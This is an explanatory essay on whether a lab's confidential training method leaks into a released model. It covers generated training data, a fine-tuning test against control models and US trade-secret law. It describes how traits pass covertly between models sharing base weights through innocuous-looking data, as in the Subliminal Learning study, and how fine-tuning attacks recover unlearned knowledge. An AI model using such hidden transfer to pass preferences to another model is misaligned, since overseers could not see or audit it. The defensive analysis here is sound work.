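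Later training may hide a lab's secrets without removing them from the model. A model might learn a confidential method from the internal corpus early on, then seem unable to reproduce it after months of training on public material. A customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose probably won't recover the method, but a rival with the weights can try hundreds of fine-tuning variations to do so.

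### Inheritance through generated data

A public model can learn the recipe without training on any internal document. Suppose the lab keeps a clean branch but trains it on 200,000 programming examples written by its internal model, and 1% of them, or 2,000, are scripts for training AI models. If the internal model uses the stall rule in 30% of those scripts, and a control model would have used it in 10%, the public model trains on 600 scripts that contain the rule instead of the 200 that general knowledge would have produced.

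The recipe was originally described in 40 documents, and the internal model has since written 600 varied examples of working code that apply the recipe's central rule. If the public model learns to write scripts in the same proportions as its training data, about 30% of its scripts will use that rule.

The public model is less likely to learn the exact file. If each of the three unusual settings appears with a probability of 0.3, about 16 of the 600 scripts contain all three, so the public model will mostly learn the conventional values. It may also learn to avoid fixed schedules, because the internal model rarely wrote them.

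The internal model could also pass on its preferences by grading the public model's answers. If it gives higher scores during reinforcement learning to scripts that wait for progress to stall, the public model learns to write such scripts, even though the internal model never wrote one for it. To avoid both routes, the lab can use a clean model to write and grade the data. A cheaper option is to compare how often the generated scripts and a control model's scripts use the rule, then discard some of the generated scripts that use it until the proportions match.

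Some traits pass from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Similar effects appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning.

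The effect depends on the two models having the same or closely matched starting weights, and it generally failed to appear when they came from different base models. The paper explains this with a mathematical argument. If a second model starts from the same weights as the first, a small training step towards imitating the first model's outputs, on any input, moves the second model's weights in broadly the same direction as the first model's training did.

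A lab that branches its internal and public models from one base meets this condition exactly. The public model stays free of internal knowledge only as long as the internal model doesn't write training data for it. The models in those experiments passed on a preference or a general tendency, and there is no evidence that a 12-line configuration file could be passed on through lists of numbers. A mild distrust of fixed schedules is closer to what was passed on. Starting the public model from different weights would block this hidden route, but the model could still learn what the 600 scripts openly contain.

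### A check before release

Asking the finished model about the recipe isn't enough, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows. A lab could do the following before it releases anything:

1. Train a control model in the same way, without the internal corpus or anything that the internal model wrote. If that costs too much, use the most recent version from before either entered the training.
2. Put the same questions to both models. Ask for the idea, ask for training scripts and supply the first lines of the configuration file.
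3. Fine-tune both models briefly on public papers and code about training schedules.
4. Ask everything again, and compare how much each model improved.

Suppose the candidate gives the stall rule in 12% of replies and the control in 10%. With 200 replies from each, this difference could easily be due to chance. After fine-tuning, the candidate gives the rule in 31% of replies and the control in 11%. Both models were trained on the same public text, so that text doesn't explain the gap, and the candidate probably still had internal knowledge of the rule that didn't show before fine-tuning.

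The lab can run a harder test than an outsider could, because it knows its other secrets. If it tried to remove 50 methods, it can retrain copies of both models on 40 of them and test for the remaining 10, as Deeb and Roger did with historical dates. The comparison with the control matters especially here because one lab's methods resemble each other, and knowing 40 might help a model guess the other 10.

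An attack may also fail because it is too weak to recover knowledge the model still has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran retraining attacks on TOFU with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. One optimizer recovered nothing from any model and another ruined all of them, so neither attack showed how robust the unlearning was. The lab should therefore include a third model that still contains the recipe and was trained only to refuse questions about it. If fine-tuning doesn't recover the recipe from that model, the test can't show that the recipe is gone from the candidate.

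The questions also must not contain the answer. Cooper objects to summaries that carry a book's own wording, and the same objection applies to any prompt that describes the stall rule and asks for a matching script. Planted canaries can supplement the check but not replace it, because a model may retain a random string quite differently from an idea.

Passing the test makes a release safer but doesn't prove that the recipe is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that their attack might miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of a model's weights. If someone later finds a better attack, a company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not weights that other people have already downloaded.

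In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on general text and a large collection of financial documents. Bloomberg kept the weights private, citing research on extracting training data from language models, but it published a detailed account of how it trained the model, including what went wrong. It could share the method because its valuable secret was the data. When an AI lab trains a model on its own research, the training data also contains the lab's methods.

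### Whether the recipe is still a trade secret

US law protects trade secrets through the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and state laws mostly modeled on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. According to an attorney's guide in the National Law Review, both have two main requirements. The information must have economic value because it isn't generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

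If someone steals the weights and extracts the recipe, the law is fairly clear, because theft is an improper means of obtaining it. The law is less clear when the lab publishes the weights, because anyone may download them and the federal statute expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. A rival who questions the model until it explains the stall rule has an obvious argument that this is reverse engineering.

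The lab could argue that the recipe isn't readily ascertainable if extracting it takes weeks of fine-tuning and a control model. That argument is much weaker if the model explains the rule to anyone who asks about training schedules. The lab could also cite its release check as a reasonable effort to keep the recipe secret, but the check could count against the lab if it showed a leak and the lab released the model anyway.

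Older law partly supports the lab. In Compulife Software v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that copying insurance quotes in bulk from a competitor's website could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But the competitor had published only answers from its database, whereas a lab that publishes weights has released the whole model.

According to the National Law Review guide, a person who acquires a secret by accident or mistake can be liable for using it if they knew, or had reason to know, about the accident or mistake before they materially changed their position in reliance on the secret. A developer who receives the recipe as ordinary advice from a chatbot has little reason to suspect it is a secret. A licence that forbids extraction might support a breach-of-contract claim, but only against people who accepted it.

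The closest recent decision is Trinidad v. OpenAI, which concerned information passing from a user to a lab, rather than out of a lab. Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* reports that a federal court in California dismissed the case in January 2026. The plaintiff said OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool. The judge found that she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, which was inconsistent with reasonable efforts to keep them secret. A lab that publishes a model's weights also shares them with people who have no such duty. But Trinidad typed in her ideas herself, while a lab may not know that its recipe can be recovered from the weights, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

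As of October 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a secret that people can recover from a model's published weights still qualifies for protection.
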